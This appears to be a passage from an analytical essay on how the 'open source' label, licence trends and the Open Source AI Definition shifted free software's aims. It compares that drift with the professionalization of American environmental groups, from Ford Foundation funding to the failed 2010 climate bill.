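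Raymond's message for executives left out morality. He told Leonard that he did not oppose closed source code in principle but thought it was usually an inferior way to make software. He did not object to a company giving away one program to help sell a closed one. When Leonard suggested that firms might join simply to gang up on Microsoft, Raymond agreed. His pitch to a chief executive began with the danger that Microsoft would crush the executive's company.

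### Stallman's objection

According to Raymond, Stallman considered adopting the new term and then decided against it. By the end of 1998 he had settled on the objection he has made ever since, which is about what people learn when they hear only about practical benefits. He accepts that almost all open source programs are also free software, and that the word "free" is ambiguous.

Suppose a company switches to Linux because it is reliable and cheap, and a seller later offers it a proprietary system that is better or costs less. Given its reasons for choosing Linux, the company should accept. It will refuse only if it values the freedom to study, change and share its software, and nobody has given it a reason to. Stallman concludes that a campaign that leaves out freedom can gain many users and still fail at his goal of protecting that freedom. He doesn't think supporters must mention freedom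 every time they speak to a business, but he thinks it is dangerous for leaving it out to become normal.

Stallman also thinks the two philosophies can lead to opposite actions. Many film and music companies want software that restricts what people do with the files they buy. Some open source supporters have proposed developing such software openly, so that more programmers can improve it. If openness makes software more powerful and reliable, as Raymond argued, it would make these restrictions harder to get around. An open source supporter could count that as a success, but Stallman would consider it worse than if the software were badly made.

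A third complaint is that "open source" suggests to most people only that they can look at the code, which is less than the official definition requires. In an earlier essay for the GNU Project, *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"*, Stallman described companies that were already taking advantage of this. Cygnus Solutions, which had started as a free software business, called itself a leader in the open source market while advertising two proprietary products. At a trade show in late 1998, an executive said that his firm would never make its product open source but might let its own support staff see the code. Listeners told Stallman that the executive had missed the point of open source. Stallman thought he had understood it, since open source promised better software and the firm could get some of that benefit without giving users any freedom.

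Raymond replied in *Shut Up And Show Them The Code* (June 1999) that the two camps differed over tactics and rhetoric, not principles. The Open Source Initiative had no position on Stallman's goals, so people who shared them could join. Talk of users' rights appealed to programmers, he argued, but confused or repelled almost everyone else. His account of the split may have been fair to the Initiative, and it fits Perens well, but it fits Raymond himself less well. He admitted in the same essay that he disputed some of Stallman's goals, and a year earlier he had told Leonard that closed code was sometimes appropriate.

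Stallman's reasoning is sound if users choose software only for the reasons they first heard, but people can come to care about a freedom after they have used it. A company that has changed its software to suit its needs has a practical reason to keep the right to do so. As evidence, Stallman cites the fact that most distributors of GNU/Linux add proprietary packages and advertise them as an advantage. That is consistent with his argument, but he doesn't show that these distributors would have behaved differently under the old name.

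### Whether the name brought the companies

Raymond claimed in June 1999 that the press and business had completely changed their attitude in the 14 months since programmers began to use the new label. He wrote that the same executives who had dismissed Stallman as a communist were now lining up to invest. He thought the movement would have reached this point five or ten years sooner if Stallman's rhetoric had worked.

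The order of events fits poorly with his argument. Netscape, the first big ally, decided to release its code before the term "open source" existed, and the old vocabulary doesn't seem to have put it off. *Anyone remember this?* (Baker, 2008) reproduces the headline of the company's announcement, which offered the code "free on the Net". Netscape also promised a licence "building on the heritage of the GNU Public License", according to a mailing-list message of the same day, *Gnomescape...when?* (1998). In the end it did not adopt the GPL, because doing so would have broken its contracts with other firms. It wrote its own licence, which allowed it to reuse outsiders' contributions in proprietary products, and Stallman urged people not to use it. This conflict between the movement and Netscape came from the company's contracts, so a different name for the movement would not have prevented it.

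Other companies had been using free software for years. Apache, a program that delivers web pages, ran more than half of all websites by the time of O'Reilly's summit. Kelty notes that Amazon and Yahoo! relied on free software, and van Rossum heard at the summit that large computer makers had paid for work on BIND, which translates web names into network addresses, while letting its developer give the results away. The claim that the movement would have succeeded five or ten years sooner with better rhetoric is also hard to believe, because neither Linux nor the web existed ten years earlier and Apache did not exist five years earlier.

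More companies did arrive after February 1998. Raymond listed the main announcements of that year, and Williams adds Apple's.

| Date | Company | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 | Corel | A small computer that ran Linux, and a plan to bring its WordPerfect word processor to Linux |
| May 1998 | Sun Microsystems and Adaptec | Membership of Linux International, an association that promoted Linux |
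| June 1998 | IBM | Sales and support of Apache as part of its WebSphere products |
| July 1998 | Oracle and Informix | Plans to bring their databases to Linux |
| September 1998 | Intel and Netscape | Minority stakes in Red Hat, a distributor of Linux |
| March 1999 | Apple | Use of Apache on its server computers |

Investors followed, buying shares in Red Hat when it went public in August 1999 and in VA Linux, formerly VA Research, when it did the same that December. VA Linux's shares rose by about 700 per cent on the first day of trading. In December 2000, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, promised that the company would invest $1 billion in Linux in 2001.

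Raymond gives few reasons for the companies' actions in his list, and most of those are his own guesses. He thought that Sun offered free licences for its Solaris operating system in August 1998 because it felt pressure from open source, and that SCO, another seller of operating systems, made its product run Linux programs because there were now so many of them. Both would be responses to the success of Linux, regardless of the label. Corel, Sun, Oracle and IBM also competed with Microsoft, so they had reason to support an operating system that Microsoft did not control. Most of them promised less than Netscape had. Oracle planned to sell a proprietary database to Linux users, which did not require it to publish any code or to agree with either Stallman or Raymond.

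Some of the reluctance before 1998 may have had nothing to do with politics. Dern suggested to Raymond that companies heard "free software" and assumed it came with no support. Internet News' *Open Minds Meet at Freeware Summit* also reported that the lack of service put off large customers. A new name might make a manager more willing to listen, but the manager would still need someone to call when the software failed. IBM addressed that need directly by promising to support Apache.

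The effect of the new name also needs to be separated from the effect of the business argument, and Netscape is the one company whose internal debate is well documented. Zawinski failed to convince managers there that sharing code was good engineering, but Hecker's paper on how it could make money helped to persuade them. Everyone involved was still using the old vocabulary, so at Netscape a business argument was enough without a new name. The name may still have helped elsewhere, because Netscape was in trouble and employed people who already knew free software well. A cautious company with no such employees might have needed more reassurance.

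Some evidence supports Raymond. In an interview excerpted in Linux Today's *Eric Raymond Interviews*, he said that the label had helped supporters inside companies, who could now give their managers material that was not "ideologically tainted". This is plausible, and more modest than his claim about a complete turnaround. Peterson also believed that the term helped, although she thought Raymond's and O'Reilly's persuasion contributed more. Stallman's account is the most persuasive, because he had good reason to deny that the approach worked. He concedes that it "has proved effective, in its own terms" and that it convinced many businesses to use free software and even to develop it. But he was referring to the whole rhetoric of open source, not specifically to the name.

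Raymond also cited searches of American newspapers and magazines, which found no mentions of "open source" software in January 1998 and a steady rise afterwards. The term was new, so the count had to start at zero and could only go up. The searches did not compare this count with mentions of "free software", so they cannot show whether the press was paying more attention to the subject or had just switched terms.

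A prediction Raymond made in April 1998 is a better test. He told Leonard that if Netscape failed, nobody would listen to the movement for another decade. The browser project went badly at first. Few outside programmers joined it, and Zawinski resigned after a year, blaming an unfinished and overcomplicated program. Companies kept turning to open source anyway. This suggests that Raymond overestimated the importance of the events he was involved in, and that the spread of Linux and Apache and the boom in internet stocks mattered more than he thought.

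Nearly all of this history comes from people who had promoted the new name. Raymond sat on VA Linux's board and held 150,000 of its shares, worth about $36 million at their first-day price. Williams interviewed both sides and was often critical of the open source camp, but O'Reilly's company published his book. Kelty observes that even scholars have to begin with the stories programmers tell about themselves. Raymond's and Peterson's accounts show what the two were trying to do, but not why executives at IBM or Oracle acted, since neither Raymond nor Peterson was in the meetings at those companies. Their accounts also leave out companies that heard the new argument and rejected it.

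Even Raymond was less certain in August 1999, when a mailing list member asked him whether free software would have spread much less, or been much worse, if Linux had not "gone corporate". In *Essay RFC delayed*, Raymond (1999) answered "Maybe not" and said he had been tired of watching from the sidelines while Microsoft took over the internet.

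## What happened to open source after 1998

After 1998 the movement had two names and two arguments for the same code. Framing theory gives a reason to expect a split, because the new name set the people who adopted it apart from Stallman. Ferree's account of resonance predicts that the demand for users' freedom would fade.

### Two camps, one body of code

Bruce Perens was the first founder to say that the aims had changed. In an open letter in February 1999, he announced that he was leaving the Open Source Initiative. He wrote that most programmers knew "free software" and "open source" meant the same thing, but that the campaign had played down freedom and overshadowed the Free Software Foundation. He also complained of abuse of the certification mark and feared that the Initiative was drifting away from its original values. His criticism carries some weight because he had written the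 Open Source Definition. But the Initiative was only a year old, and part of his complaint was about Raymond personally.

Stallman called free software and open source separate movements but did not treat open source as an enemy. In his older essay for the GNU Project, he contrasted them with the radical groups of the 1960s, which had a reputation for splitting over details of strategy and then fighting each other. The two software movements disagreed about principles but mostly agreed about what to do, so they could work on the same projects. Stallman still wanted credit for the free software movement, and he avoided the words "open" and "closed" so that nobody would mistake him for an open source supporter.

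The licences made this cooperation easy, because a programmer could send a correction to Linux without choosing between the two camps. The GPL meets the Open Source Definition, and the Free Software Foundation accepts the common permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, as free. Stallman thought the Definition slightly too loose and considered a few of the licences the Initiative had approved too restrictive, but these were exceptions.

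The Free Software Foundation and the Open Source Initiative formally cooperated less often. In 2011 they jointly asked the US Department of Justice to examine the software company Novell's sale of 882 patents to a group that included Microsoft, Apple and Oracle. The Open Source Initiative, founded 13 years earlier, called the collaboration unprecedented.

The camps disagreed most sharply in practice over version 3 of the GPL, which the Free Software Foundation published in 2007. Some manufacturers, including TiVo, which made video recorders, had put GPL software into devices that would not run modified versions, so owners could read and change the code but could not use the result. Stallman wanted the licence to prevent this. Torvalds thought a licence should require people to share their changes to the code but should not restrict hardware design, so Linux stayed on version 2. Stallman had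 predicted that the two philosophies would sometimes lead to opposite decisions, as they did here. The new name probably did not cause this disagreement, since Torvalds had never shared Stallman's view of proprietary software.

### What developers called themselves

In 2002, researchers at the University of Maastricht ran what was then the largest survey of free and open source developers, with funding from the European Union. They called it FLOSS, for "free/libre/open source software", to avoid taking sides. Of the 2,784 developers who completed it, nearly half identified with the free software community, about a third with the open source community, and the rest with neither. Ghosh's *Understanding Free Software Developers* notes that "free software" was the more popular term among developers, even though the press and policymakers concentrated on "open source".

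If this is right, outsiders adopted the new name much faster than the people who wrote the code did. That fits the April 1998 summit, where programmers had chosen the term for other people to use.

The survey's sample is a serious weakness. No register of free software developers exists, and Ghosh concluded that a representative sample was impossible. *FLOSS 2013* (Robles, Arjona-Reina and colleagues, 2014) describes the original as an open web survey whose participants selected themselves, although Ghosh had described them as a random draw from the whole population. People with strong feelings about the movement were probably more likely to respond. Reiter (2003) called the findings "highly questionable" for this reason in *Free Software Usage Studies*, a message to a Free Software Foundation Europe mailing list.

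Geography may have mattered too. About 71 per cent of the respondents lived in Europe or Russia, and few lived in Asia, where many developers could not easily answer a questionnaire in English. French and Spanish speakers say *logiciel libre* and *software libre*, which do not suggest that the software costs nothing, so they had less need than Americans did to replace the term "free software".

For another survey from the same period, the Boston Consulting Group and the Open Source Development Network invited developers from mature projects on SourceForge, an American code-hosting site. According to Ghosh, these developers were less hostile to proprietary software companies than the FLOSS respondents. He thought that a sample from Savannah, the Free Software Foundation's own site, could have given quite different results. Stallman points out in a note to his essay that even on SourceForge,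 outside his own circle, a considerable fraction of developers said they were motivated by the belief that software should be free.

Robles and colleagues repeated the FLOSS survey in 2013 with over 2,000 contributors, and again asked about free software and open source. They recruited respondents the same way, so the two surveys are comparable in form, but any difference in their results could still mean either that developers changed their minds or that different developers answered.

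### The move to permissive licences

Licences record what programmers did, so they avoid some of the problems with surveys. Unlike a copyleft licence such as the GPL, a permissive licence lets a company put the code into a closed product. If programmers stopped caring about users' freedom, one might expect them to choose copyleft less often.

They did choose it less often. The longest counts come from companies that check their customers' software for licence problems. Black Duck found that licences of the GPL family covered about 70 per cent of open source projects in 2008 and about 57 per cent at the end of 2011. WhiteSource, a competitor that later changed its name to Mend, counted all copyleft licences:

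| Year | Copyleft | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 59% | 41% |
| 2019 | 33% | 67% |
| 2021 | 22% | 78% |

The two companies used different databases and categories, so their figures do not form a single series. Both sell services to firms that worry about licences, and neither published enough detail for outsiders to repeat the count. Counting packages also gives a ten-line JavaScript utility the same weight as Linux. JavaScript programmers publish many small packages, usually under permissive licences, so their growing share of all software would lower the copyleft percentage even if nobody else changed licence. John Sullivan of the Free Software Foundation looked at the packages in Debian in 2012 and found that use of the GPL family was rising. He had an interest in that result, but his sample had an advantage over a raw count of published packages, because Debian is a collection that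 people maintain and use.

Even if copyleft's decline is real, its timing fits badly with the idea that the new name caused it, because copyleft was still dominant ten years after 1998. Permissive licences are also older than the term "open source", and Apache, the most successful program at O'Reilly's summit, had one.

An author can choose a permissive licence and still be committed to software freedom. Stallman regards such licences as free, and in 2001 he supported one for the code of the Ogg Vorbis audio format because he wanted the format to displace the patented MP3. Many companies avoid copyleft code, so an author who wants the widest possible use may choose a permissive licence for reasons Stallman would recognize.

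Drift can also happen without a change of licence. Linux has used version 2 of the GPL throughout this period, yet it now runs inside locked devices and on the servers of companies that never have to publish their changes. A count of licences would not show this drift, because Linux was copyleft in 1998 and still is.

### Who decides what counts as open source

The Open Source Definition sets ten conditions for a licence. For example, the licence must let people modify the program and pass it on, and it may not exclude any person, group or field of work. The Open Source Initiative reviews licences and publishes a list of those that pass, but it does not own the term "open source". It wanted to register the term as a certification mark, which would have let it sue people who misused it. Peterson had proposed the term because it described the software clearly, however, and it was too descriptive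 to qualify. In 1999 the Initiative settled for a mark on the words "OSI Certified".

People soon gave "open source" their own meanings. The GNU Project essay quotes the novelist Neal Stephenson, who thought it meant only that anyone could get the source code, and the state of Kansas, which published a similar definition. At a meeting for open source developers in August 1998, several companies said they would make part of their work open source and sell proprietary additions. The founder of one said the company would put as little into the shared program as the community would tolerate.

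Stallman doubted that a registered mark would have stopped this, because a company can benefit from the reputation of open source without calling its product open source. IBM once announced that users of a new technology could collaborate with the company "as is common in the open source community", although the technology's licence did not qualify as open source at the time. Stallman thought IBM was sincere, and the company later changed the licence. He also noticed that companies rarely misused the term "free software" in this way, perhaps because it sounded too idealistic. A name that puts companies off has at least the advantage that few outsiders will want to take it over.

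The Definition faced a harder test after 2018. Cloud companies such as Amazon were selling access to open source databases and keeping most of the revenue, so the firms that had written the databases changed their licences to stop them. Critics call the new licences "source-available" because they let anyone read the code but forbid some uses. MongoDB's Server Side Public License, for example, requires anyone who offers the program as a service to publish all the software that runs the service. The Open Source Initiative ruled that this requirement discriminates against a field of work.

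| Program | Change of licence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | Copyleft to source-available, 2018 | Debian, Fedora and Red Hat stopped distributing it |
| Elasticsearch | Permissive to source-available, 2021 | Amazon started a rival version, OpenSearch; the company added a copyleft option in 2024 |
| Terraform | Weak copyleft to source-available, 2023 | Users and competitors started OpenTofu |
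| Redis | Permissive to source-available, 2024 | Amazon, Google and others backed a rival version, Valkey; the company added a copyleft option in 2025 |

Distributors refused the software, and competitors used their right to continue from the last open version, all without a court being involved. The Definition therefore had some force without a trademark, at least where large companies had money at stake in enforcing it. When Elastic and Redis came back to open source, they chose the Affero GPL, a copyleft licence that covers software running on a server. Their motive was commercial, since they wanted protection from Amazon, but the licence they needed came from Stallman's Free Software Foundation.

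### The dispute over open source AI

To change an ordinary program, a user needs its source code. An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. People can modify a model by training its weights further, but without the training data they cannot fully study how it came to behave as it does or build it again.

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. To qualify, a developer must release the model's weights and training code, but can describe the training data instead of releasing it if the description is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The Initiative argued that developers often have no legal right to publish their data, as with medical records, and that requiring them to do so would leave very few open source models.

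Critics thought the Initiative had given up the essential part. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software projects and enforces their licences, wrote that the definition eroded the meaning of "open source" and called for its withdrawal. The Free Software Foundation said it was working on its own criteria and that a free system would need free training data. In March 2025 Kuhn and Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped draft version 3 of the GPL, stood for the Initiative's board. The Initiative did not count votes for them because they had not signed its board agreement as written, so the election did not show how many members agreed with them.

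Meta objected from the other direction. It had been calling its Llama models open source, although their licence forbids some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission. Llama 2 failed the new definition, as did Phi-2 from Microsoft, a sponsor of the Initiative. The models that passed came mostly from non-profit and academic groups, including EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. If corporate sponsors had captured the Initiative, they would probably have secured a definition that their own models could meet. The compromise on data still resembles the drift Perens had feared, because it relaxed a condition that important allies would have found hard to satisfy.

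Governments have since begun to write their own definitions. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has excused the developers of some open source models from part of its paperwork. To qualify, a developer must license the model so that anyone can use, change and distribute it, and must publish the weights, but need not publish the training data itself. Companies now have a legal reason to want the label, and European regulators can decide who gets it without consulting either camp.

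### Did users lose their freedom?

Doctorow (2025), in *Semantic drift versus ethical drift*, argues that the different philosophies behind the two names slowly separated open source from free software. At first, he argues, all open code was also free, and vice versa. But each new technology forced a choice, and open source supporters asked whether it would improve the code while free software supporters asked whether it would make anyone freer. Their answers determined which projects attracted volunteers, who spoke at conferences and the terms of new licences. In his account, small differences accumulated until the largest technology companies had full control of their software and everyone else had only the right to look at it.

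Doctorow credits this argument to Benjamin Mako Hill, a communication scholar at the University of Washington. But Hill (2018), in *Whither Peer Production?*, a keynote to free software supporters, says little about names. He attributes the outcome to companies learning the movement's methods. Early activists wrote free software even though they expected it to be worse and to pay less. The economist Fabio Landini calls this extra effort a "cultural subsidy" because it supported experiments that a firm with a profitable product had no reason to try. The activists discovered that large numbers of loosely organized volunteers could sometimes produce better software than a company. Open source advocates then used this discovery to persuade businesses, which found ways to get the same benefits while keeping control.

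Hill's main example is the iPhone. Apple at first allowed only its own programs on the phone. Users broke the restrictions to install others, many of which were free software. Apple responded with the App Store, which anyone could write programs for, but Apple decided which ones people could install. By 2018 the store offered more than two million programs.

Even where the code itself is free, Hill argues, companies can keep the freedom for themselves in three ways:

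- A permissive licence lets them withhold the source code of their version.
- A locked device prevents its owner from running a modified version.
- A program on the company's own server is out of the user's reach.

Only the use of permissive licences depends much on what programmers believe, and so perhaps on the name they use. Version 2 of the GPL, released in 1991, imposes obligations only when somebody distributes a copy, so a company that runs a modified program on its own servers has none. This gap would have existed even if nobody had ever said "open source", but the name may have had more effect on how programmers responded to it. The Free Software Foundation published the Affero GPL in 2007 to close the gap, and most large projects did not adopt it. Programmers who habitually asked Doctorow's second question would have had a stronger reason to do so.

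Doctorow is less convincing when he says that the neglect of freedom helped to improve code for drones, surveillance and deportation. The first of Stallman's four freedoms is to run a program for any purpose, so free software licences permit these uses too. Doctorow himself thinks licences with ethical restrictions will keep failing, because nobody can define a term like "military use" precisely enough. Creative Commons, which writes licences for art and text, produced a 255-page study of what "noncommercial" means, and its users still disagree.

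Wide adoption arguably served freedom. Hill reports that free software runs nearly all supercomputers, a large majority of servers and most smartphones. A student or a small company can use, study and change much of the code that Google uses. In 2017 Barcelona and the Indian state of Kerala made free software compulsory in government, which would have been difficult without mature programs and firms to support them. Doctorow adds that everyone who comes to open source for its quality is a potential recruit to free software.

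People who never read code can also benefit, because others can inspect a program for faults or continue it when its owner changes the terms, as happened with Redis. Hill agrees that Android is better as free software than it would have been as a proprietary system, though he thinks phone manufacturers gain far more from this than phone owners do. A fair comparison is with the phones and servers people would otherwise have had, most of which would have been entirely proprietary.

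Hill and Doctorow disagree here, and their disagreement affects the verdict on drift. Doctorow writes that freedom mattered and that "when we forgot about it, we lost it". Hill told his audience that things were no worse than in 1990. Hill is closer to the truth for most people, because they had no free software to lose in 1990. The exceptions are people who once ran a program on their own computer, where they could keep an old version or change it, and now have to use a company's website for the same work.

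## How American environmentalism became professional

The new name "open source" arrived along with companies, foundations and paid staff, so its effects cannot be fully separated from theirs. American environmentalism does not have this problem because it kept its name. From the late 1960s, its organizations hired lawyers, scientists and lobbyists and took money from large foundations. They gained allies in government and business but fell out with some of their founders and with local activists.

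### The Ford Foundation's conditions

On 22 April 1970, some 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day, with marches and teaching about pollution and the loss of natural resources. Mayer Zald, who helped develop the theory of professional movements, used it as an example in the Stanford Social Innovation Review to argue that a movement can draw attention to a grievance but can rarely set up a lasting programme by itself. It needs professionals and officials, who often alter its demands so that politicians will accept them.

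In 1967 scientists and residents on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) to fight the pesticide DDT in court. Its lawyer, Victor Yannacone, described his approach in an Earth Day speech as "sue the bastards". By 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund had also formed. Sabin (2015), in *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order*, credits the new law groups with helping to push DDT off the American market, defeating a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and delaying the Alaskan oil pipeline for more than three years.

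The Ford Foundation provided most of their money. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, a donor association, Ford launched NRDC with $410,000 and had given it $2.6 million by 1977. The Roundtable's *Ford invents advocacy philanthropy* cites a 1975 survey of 86 public-interest law groups, which had received $61 million in five years, more than half of it from Ford.

The money came with conditions. Sabin found in the foundation's archives that Ford:

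- made two groups of founders, one of New York lawyers and one mostly of Yale law students, merge to form NRDC
- withheld a grant from the Center for Law and Social Policy for more than a year, until it had put establishment lawyers on its board
- pressed Bruce Terris, one of that centre's founders, to give up either his Democratic Party post or his place at the centre
- had a committee of four senior lawyers review each group's board and the panel that approved its lawsuits.

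Terris left for private practice. Yannacone complained that EDF had forced him out to satisfy the Ford Foundation, although he and his colleagues also disagreed about many other things. Notes from a 1969 meeting at the foundation describe him as someone who "could not be advised, guided or controlled".

Ford had reasons to be careful. According to InfluenceWatch's *Sierra Club*, a profile by a conservative watchdog, the club lost its charitable status in 1966 when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) revoked it after the club bought newspaper advertisements against a bill in Congress. In 1969 congressmen questioned Ford's president about grants they considered political. A year later the IRS refused to treat NRDC's lawsuits as charitable work, and relented only after members of both parties objected.

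Marian Wright Edelman, who ran a law group for poor people, said, "I wouldn't go to Ford for money, because I don't want their conditions." She raised money from many small foundations so that none of them could cripple her group by withdrawing its support. Ralph Nader's Public Citizen got its money from individual donations and sales of its publications. A legal organization could therefore refuse Ford's terms, though it might have to grow more slowly.

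Ford had its greatest influence on NRDC before the group had a record to depart from, so movement capture by a funder does not describe NRDC's case well. Ford's conditions dealt mainly with who ran the groups and how respectable they looked, and the lawyers kept suing federal agencies and large companies. Ford's influence is easier to see in the absence of people such as Yannacone and Terris than in any cause the groups dropped.

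### The Group of Ten and the turn to markets

The Ford Foundation cut back its support for public-interest law in 1979, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex* notes. By then the larger groups were recruiting members by mail. After Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his interior secretary, James Watt, set out to open more public land to mining and drilling, and the Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in three years. Most of the new members paid their dues and left the work to the staff.

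Reagan's election also led the heads of the big organizations to start meeting regularly in Washington. Reporters and activists called the organizations the Group of Ten: EDF, NRDC, the Sierra Club, the National Audubon Society, the National Wildlife Federation, the Wilderness Society, the Izaak Walton League, the National Parks and Conservation Association, Friends of the Earth and the Environmental Policy Institute. Some were decades-old clubs of hunters and birdwatchers, and others were law groups barely ten years old. The group fits Staggenborg's finding that paid staff make coalitions easier to maintain.

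EDF went furthest in changing its argument. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) describes how its director, Fred Krupp, called in the 1980s for an end to "relentlessly negative" environmentalism. He wanted to work with companies and use market forces, so that protecting nature would also serve "growth, jobs, taxpayer and stockholder interests". In 1990 EDF and McDonald's began a joint project to reduce the chain's waste, and McDonald's replaced its polystyrene boxes with paper wraps.

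Other groups also moved towards business. Andrew Hoffman, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, contrasts the first Earth Day, whose speakers denounced corporations, with the twentieth anniversary, which corporations helped to pay for. He later studied 69 of the largest environmental organizations and found that nearly two-thirds had business partnerships. Those with partnerships had an average budget of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for the rest. Companies may prefer partners that are already large, so this difference does not show that the partnerships made the groups rich. Partnerships were also much more common among groups that conserve land and wildlife (73 per cent) than among those that fight pollution (18 per cent), whose work more often sets them against companies.

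### Sulphur dioxide trading

Krupp's approach had its best result with acid rain. Coal-burning power plants in the Midwest released sulphur dioxide that damaged lakes and forests in the Northeast. George H. W. Bush had promised during his 1988 campaign to act on acid rain. EDF worked with his White House on a trading system, which Congress adopted in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Many environmentalists disliked selling permission to pollute.

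The law limited total emissions and divided the limit into allowances of one ton each. Plants that could cut their emissions cheaply could sell their spare allowances to plants that could not. In theory, this would achieve the same reduction at a lower cost than making every plant meet the same standard. The limits applied to 110 of the dirtiest plants from 1995 and to almost all large fossil-fuel plants from 2000. Officials measured emissions continuously at the chimney, so the results are unusually well documented.

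| Year | Sulphur dioxide from power plants (million tons, rounded) |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 17 |
| 1990 | 16 |
| 1995 | 12 |
| 2000 | 11 |
| 2005 | 10 |
| 2010 | 5 |

Emissions fell while the country burned more coal, and they fell below the final cap of just under 9 million tons. Cutting them cost less than almost anyone had expected. At one point in 1996 an allowance sold for about $70, after forecasts of several hundred dollars.

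Trading was only partly responsible for the falls in emissions and costs. Ellerman and Montero (1998) found that emissions had begun to fall before the programme started, mainly because railway deregulation had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming cheaper to deliver. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000) attributed much of the fall in costs to cheaper coal and better technology. New federal and state rules contributed more to the steep drop in emissions after 2005 than the original market did.

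Trading also affected who breathed the pollution. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2018) compared the programme in 2002 with alternatives that did not allow trading. They estimated that trading had saved power companies more than $200 million that year but had raised the damage to health by more than $2 billion, because it shifted emissions towards places where more people lived. A national total of emissions would not show that shift. The programme as a whole still did far more good than harm, and EDF still aimed to reduce pollution, though its methods had changed a great deal since Yannacone's day.

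Professional staff helped win this victory. A protest group could have demanded a cut in emissions, but it would have struggled to design a market and defend the design to White House economists. EDF also needed a willing president and Congress. The Senate passed the final bill 89 to 10.

### The climate bill of 2010

In 2007 EDF, NRDC and several other large groups joined more than two dozen chief executives in the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They wanted to extend "cap and trade", the policy used against acid rain, to greenhouse gases across the whole economy. Each member paid $100,000 a year and sent its leader to long negotiations over targets and allowances. USCAP published its plan in January 2009, and in June the House of Representatives passed a climate bill by 219 to 212. The bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, where no Republican would support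 it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks the alliance misjudged the Republican Party. The alliance's members assumed that if they won over big companies, the companies would bring Republican senators with them. They needed those senators because Democrats from states with fossil-fuel reserves reliably voted against limits on carbon, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013). But Republican politicians had come to fear conservative activists and donors. Even John McCain, who had sponsored earlier climate bills, backed away.

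Skocpol also argues that the negotiations were lopsided. A company could bargain inside USCAP for the most favourable terms while belonging to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no second option, because the alliance would collapse if they publicly demanded something tougher, and Krupp had built his career on such alliances. They gave way repeatedly, for example on how many allowances polluters would get free. This account of goal drift is more specific than the claim that money corrupts. The groups wanted strong limits as much as ever, but they conceded because they needed an agreement more than their partners did.

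The alliance left the job of persuading the public to separate advertising campaigns. One, Clean Energy Works, spent about $50 million on advertisements that promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". Consultants advised environmentalists to talk about jobs, health and national defence, and not to mention global warming. One environmental leader who had worked on the bill later told Skocpol, "I can't work on a problem if I cannot name it." This change of argument also seems to have left people with little idea of what the bill would do. In a poll of May 2009, only 24 per cent said they understood the term "cap and trade". Opponents made the easily understood claim that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

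Skocpol compares this with the campaign for Barack Obama's health insurance law, which passed in March 2010. A coalition of unions and community groups, Health Care for America Now, spent $47 million over two years, much of it on local organizations that could press members of Congress in their own districts. The coalition demanded more than the Democratic leadership would accept but supported the final compromise. The climate campaign had more money but no comparable network, so when bargaining in Washington failed, nobody was left to push for a different bill.

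Skocpol's report angered many environmentalists, partly because of the Guardian's headline, *Climate Change Inaction the Fault of Environmental Groups, Report Says* (2013). In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, she protested that she had named Republican extremism as the main obstacle and had hardly used the word "blame". Joe Romm of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thought she had let Obama off too lightly. She had already answered both the complaint that Obama should have put climate first and the claim that the recession had doomed the bill, pointing out that these excuses conflict because the first implies that the bill could have passed and the second that nobody should have tried. A more sympathetic reply, Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, agreed with her about the Republicans but added that most politicians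 and journalists had failed to see the change coming too.

The comparison with health care has limits. Health reform was an old Democratic priority, and all 60 members of the Senate Democratic caucus voted for it in December 2009. Carbon limits divided the party by region, as Skocpol acknowledges. A network of local groups might have won over a few reluctant Democrats, but probably not enough to replace every missing Republican. Her argument better explains why the environmental groups conceded so much and had no second plan than why the bill failed. Similar organizations had promoted a similar policy in 1990 and won, so professionalization alone cannot account for the defeat.

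### Brower, Earth First! and the letters of 1990

David Brower became the Sierra Club's first executive director in 1952. He led its campaigns against dams in the Grand Canyon, and the club's membership grew from about 7,000 to more than 70,000. His opponents accused him of overspending and acting without permission, and he wanted to fight a nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon, a site the club had accepted. In 1969 members elected a board hostile to him, and he resigned and founded Friends of the Earth.

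Brower was the paid executive and the people who removed him were volunteers, so his removal is hard to read as professionals defeating a rebel. His later break with Friends of the Earth fits the theory better. In the mid-1980s its board decided to move the headquarters from San Francisco to Washington to concentrate on lobbying, and Brower fought the decision and left.

Professionalization contributed more directly to the founding of Earth First! in 1980. Dave Foreman, one of its founders, had lobbied for the Wilderness Society. In 1979 the Forest Service recommended protecting only about 15 million of the 62 million acres of roadless land it had reviewed. Foreman concluded that environmentalists had made moderate demands, behaved reasonably and lost. *Environmental NGOs at a crossroads?* (Berny and Rootes, 2018) similarly describes the founders as frustrated by the "timidity and inaction"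 of established groups. Earth First! rejected compromise and formal organization, and its supporters blocked logging roads and sometimes sabotaged machinery.

Foreman also hoped that a more extreme group would make the Sierra Club look moderate, which is called the positive radical flank effect. Because he intended the split partly to help the Sierra Club, it was not simply a loss of cohesion. The split was also not permanent, since both Foreman and Brower sat on the Sierra Club's board in the mid-1990s.

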